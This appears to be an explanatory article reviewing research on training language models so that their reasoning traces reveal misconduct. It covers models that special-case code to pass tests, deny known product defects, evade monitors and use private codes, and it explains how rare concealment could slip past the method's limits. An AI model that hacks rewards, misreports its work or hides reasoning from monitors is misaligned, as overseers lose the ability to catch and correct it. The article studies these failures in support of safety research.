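| "I'll write the function." | Genuine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "I'll write the function." | Special-cased | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The open plan to cheat gets the same reward as the honest plan, and the vague traces get zero. A misleading trace gets a negative reward. If the last trace had explained how to count the days, the probability of the special-cased function given that trace would have been only 0.1, and the reward would have been about −1.4.

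Average informativeness can rise just because clear traces become clearer. To prevent this, the method caps the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile. In a group of 16, the four most informative traces count as equally good, so training focuses on the differences among the rest. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded average informativeness instead, both the average trace and the worst traces got lower monitorability ratings in every comparison.

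### Discouraging private codes

The reward depends on what the model itself can predict from a trace, not on what a monitor can predict. If the model learned to special-case whenever it wrote "I'll count the days", a trace with that phrase could earn a high reward while misleading every other reader.

The method therefore limits how far the outputs that follow a given trace can depart from what the starting model would have written after the same trace. It measures the departure with the χ² divergence,

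Σ (p − q)² / q,

where q is the starting model's probability for each possible output and p is the new model's. Suppose the starting model special-cases 10% of the time after a trace that explains the honest method. If the new model does so 20% of the time, the divergence is 0.11. If it does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 7.1, far above the limit of 0.4 that Anwar and colleagues used in two of their experiments.

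The limit still lets the model change which traces it writes. The reward for informativeness adjusts only the tokens in the trace, and the limit adjusts only those in the output.

### Revelation and replacement

A model that hides its shortcuts can earn this reward in two ways. It can keep special-casing but state the plan in its trace (revelation), or it can stop special-casing and write a genuine solution that follows from its trace (replacement).

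The reward doesn't favour either route, so the outcome depends largely on what the starting model can already do. If it can solve the problem but almost never admits to cheating, replacement is easier. If the problem is too hard for it, revelation may be the only route.

Revelation makes misconduct easier for an overseer to catch but doesn't reduce it. Replacement reduces misconduct, but any that remains may still be hidden. A developer who wanted only revelation could instead limit changes in the overall mix of outputs, which would keep the rate of cheating roughly constant. But that limit would still allow individual traces to take on new meanings, as long as the effects on the overall mix cancelled out.

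### Repairing traces that conceal misconduct

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on the small coding model they had trained to evade a monitor, and on the GPT-OSS-120B model that had learned to hide product defects after training on documents about monitoring.

| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Product defects, before | Product defects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with misconduct | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
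| Misconduct the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Other responses wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |
| Responses with misconduct the monitor missed | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

For product defects, misconduct means denying a known defect, and the first and last rows cover only questions about defective products. The last row is the average rate of misconduct multiplied by the average share of it that the monitor missed.

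Replacement accounted for most of the drop in missed hacks on the coding task. The monitor would have missed hacks in about 26% of responses if only the hacking rate had changed, and in 54% if only the detection rate had changed. Revelation mattered more for product defects, where better detection alone would have cut missed denials from 34% to about 4%, and fewer denials alone would have cut them to 15%.

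The coding model also solved more problems, up from 11.2% to 48.6%, even though this stage didn't reward correct code. To find out why, the researchers had the damaged model write code using the repaired model's traces. It solved 12.0% of the problems with its own traces and 47.6% with the repaired model's, close to the 48.2% that the repaired model solved with the same traces. The improvement therefore came from the traces. Both models used them in much the same way, which is good evidence that the gain didn't depend on a new private encoding.

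Without the limit on outputs, the coding model hacked less, but the monitor wrongly flagged 20% of the other responses, and only 21% of the solutions were correct. Many of the hacks had become ordinary failures. On the product-defect task, by contrast, removing the limit eliminated the denials.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Denials of product defects fell to 14% after 500 training steps but rose to 25% after 700, and the final rate varied widely between runs. Detection improved more steadily.

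### Repairing compressed traces

The third damaged model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to write shorter traces during 200 steps of training with a length penalty. Anwar and colleagues then applied their method with a looser limit of 1. On science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings.

A developer could also recover some monitorability by compressing the traces less. The researchers' data include the model after only 100 steps of compression, so the two approaches can be compared. The savings and losses in both columns below are relative to the model after 200 steps.

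| Questions | 200 steps of compression, then the new training | 100 steps of compression only |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 56% of loss recovered, 80% of savings kept | 44% of loss avoided, 83% of savings kept |
| Broad academic | 42% recovered, 82% kept | 44% avoided, 85% kept |
| Competition mathematics | 24% recovered, 73% kept | 44% avoided, 76% kept |

The new training did somewhat better on the science questions, which resembled its training questions. On the other two sets, stopping compression early did at least as well. Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise, but the experiment gives little reason to compress traces heavily and repair them afterward. The method is more useful to a developer who already has a heavily compressed model.

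### Models with no deliberate damage

The method also made some undamaged models easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of harmful requests, then had monitors read part of each trace and predict whether the response would be unsafe. Two monitors improved by 3 to 11 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe responses. On one of the three sets, the model gave unsafe responses about as often as before, so the improvement there probably didn't come from better behaviour.

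GPT-OSS-120B had less room to improve. Its monitorability rating on science questions rose from 3.79 to 3.84 out of 4, but its traces became 44% longer. Accuracy hardly changed, so the main drawback was the extra computation.

This training can quickly make traces much longer. On questions of ethical judgement that included a nudge toward one answer, a smaller model's traces grew from 35 sentences to 78 after 50 training steps and to 135 after 100. The share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24% to 32% by step 50, but such passages made up a smaller part of each trace. The researchers chose to report step 50 after seeing how wordy the later traces were.

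### Whether this counts as grading

In a December 2026 post about the paper, Anwar and colleagues say their method avoids "training against the monitor" because it needs neither labels nor a monitor. The model therefore has no particular monitor to evade, but the method still grades traces because their contents affect their reward. Unlike the grading that caused obfuscation, it doesn't penalize a trace for admitting misconduct.

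The framework in Kaufmann and colleagues' *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* helps explain when this protection might fail. A reward for informative traces can conflict with other rewards the developer uses at the same time, even though it doesn't by itself conflict with an accurate description of the work.

In their earlier information-theory paper, Anwar and colleagues added a similar reward and also rewarded models for traces that a monitor judged innocent. The coding model stopped hacking, and the mathematics model never started. On the Lean task, hacking fell but didn't disappear. A model could earn all the rewards on these tasks by solving them honestly, at least when it was capable of doing so.

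They also built a task in which honest work could not satisfy every reward. A model had to solve simple equations while making a monitor predict that it would get them wrong. They ran this five times with a 3-billion-parameter model. In one run, the model gave up on fooling the monitor and wrote clear working. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, for example by including mistakes in the trace and ignoring them in the answer. In the fifth, it wrote traces that the monitor couldn't decode. That run had by far the highest estimated information, but the model's accuracy on the equations collapsed.

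The earlier paper acknowledges that the reward doesn't discourage private codes. It suggests calculating the probabilities with a different model, such as the monitor, so that codes unreadable to that model would earn little reward. But this would give the model being trained a particular reader to exploit, which the current method avoids. The later paper's limit on outputs addresses codes without involving another reader.

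The method also complicates the rule that reward code should never receive traces. It would fail Redwood Research's leak test by design, because replacing a trace changes the reward. A developer could confine the method to a separate training stage and keep testing the reward code in every other stage. But engineers would then have a legitimate reason to connect traces to rewards, so accidental connections might be harder to notice.

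### What accounting theory predicts

In the accounting model of manipulated reports, a manager who earns more for reporting a high profit has a reason to exaggerate. Paying the manager for accuracy instead removes that reason. The theory therefore predicts less concealment when a developer rewards traces for being informative than when the developer penalises them for looking suspicious.

But training uses the same model to write the trace and to judge whether it is informative. This is like paying a manager a bonus based on how well he can work out the true profit from his own report. He knows how much he exaggerated and can subtract it, so he earns the full bonus even if the owner can't make the same correction. The limit on outputs reduces this problem by discouraging changes in what a trace means, but it can't correct a misleading meaning that the starting model already had.

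A bakery manager who predicts 40 unsold loaves can also make her forecast accurate by baking extra so that 40 are left. Similarly, in replacement, the model changes its output as well as its description. This is welcome when it leads to correct code, but in the coding run without the limit it led to worse solutions.

The reward may also encourage traces that include information an overseer doesn't need, such as the names of variables in the code. The earlier paper shows that if training only adds information about the output, no property of the output becomes harder to monitor. But training could instead replace useful information with something that predicts more of the output, such as a long passage copied from it.

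### Selective openness

The most serious concern is that a model could write informative traces on ordinary tasks but hide its reasoning when it has something to conceal. Anwar and colleagues say training shouldn't make models better at this, but accept that no training objective can guarantee it.

They checked whether their method gave the compressed model more control over its traces. The model followed instructions about the content of its traces 9.1% of the time before the new training, compared with 8.2% afterward under the tighter limit and 9.3% under the looser one. This is reassuring because OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase such control. But the test doesn't measure whether the model conceals anything, only how often it follows instructions, and the model had little control to begin with.

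In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B about the reward and watched for attempts to exploit it. When they told the model that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. With a more detailed prompt that explained how to hack the reward, the share was 26%.

A language model used to detect deliberate exploitation found it in only about 1% of responses. Anwar and colleagues concluded that current models don't seem to game the reward, and that copying the answer did not meaningfully change the estimated information. That is plausible, since an answer that is likely after every trace receives little reward, even if one trace repeats it many times. But the detector would probably have missed a model that exploited the reward without mentioning it.

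Rare concealment is harder to remove because the method needs some difference between traces to reinforce. Suppose that all 16 traces in a group explain the honest method in the same words, but one function is special-cased. Any given function is then equally probable after every trace, so all 16 traces score zero and training does nothing about the hidden shortcut.

The limit on outputs could also miss a rare code, because it applies to an average over responses. In the earlier example, using a trace as a code for special-casing produced a divergence of 7.1. If the model used that code in 5% of responses and changed nothing else, the average would be about 0.36, within the limit of 0.4.

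### What remains untested

The method repaired only concealment that the researchers had created. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work on failures that arise naturally in stronger models. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown whether its benefits persist after further training or under renewed pressure to evade a monitor. They also don't yet know how to control monitorability and behaviour separately, or whether the gains are compatible with short traces.

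In an online debate, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant raises a practical objection to repairs of this kind. They expect a developer who finds a finished model hard to monitor to fine-tune it a little instead of repeating an expensive training run. The developer's staff, who would have strong incentives to release the model, would then argue about whether the repair was good enough. The participant also points out that monitorability tests cover only behaviours researchers already know to look for.

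That objection is especially strong here because the method aims to make traces informative about misconduct that nobody has anticipated. Better detection of special-cased code and hidden product defects is encouraging, but a developer would also need to test the repaired model on kinds of misconduct that were not used to design the repair. Training the model again under pressure to evade a monitor would show whether the improvement lasts.
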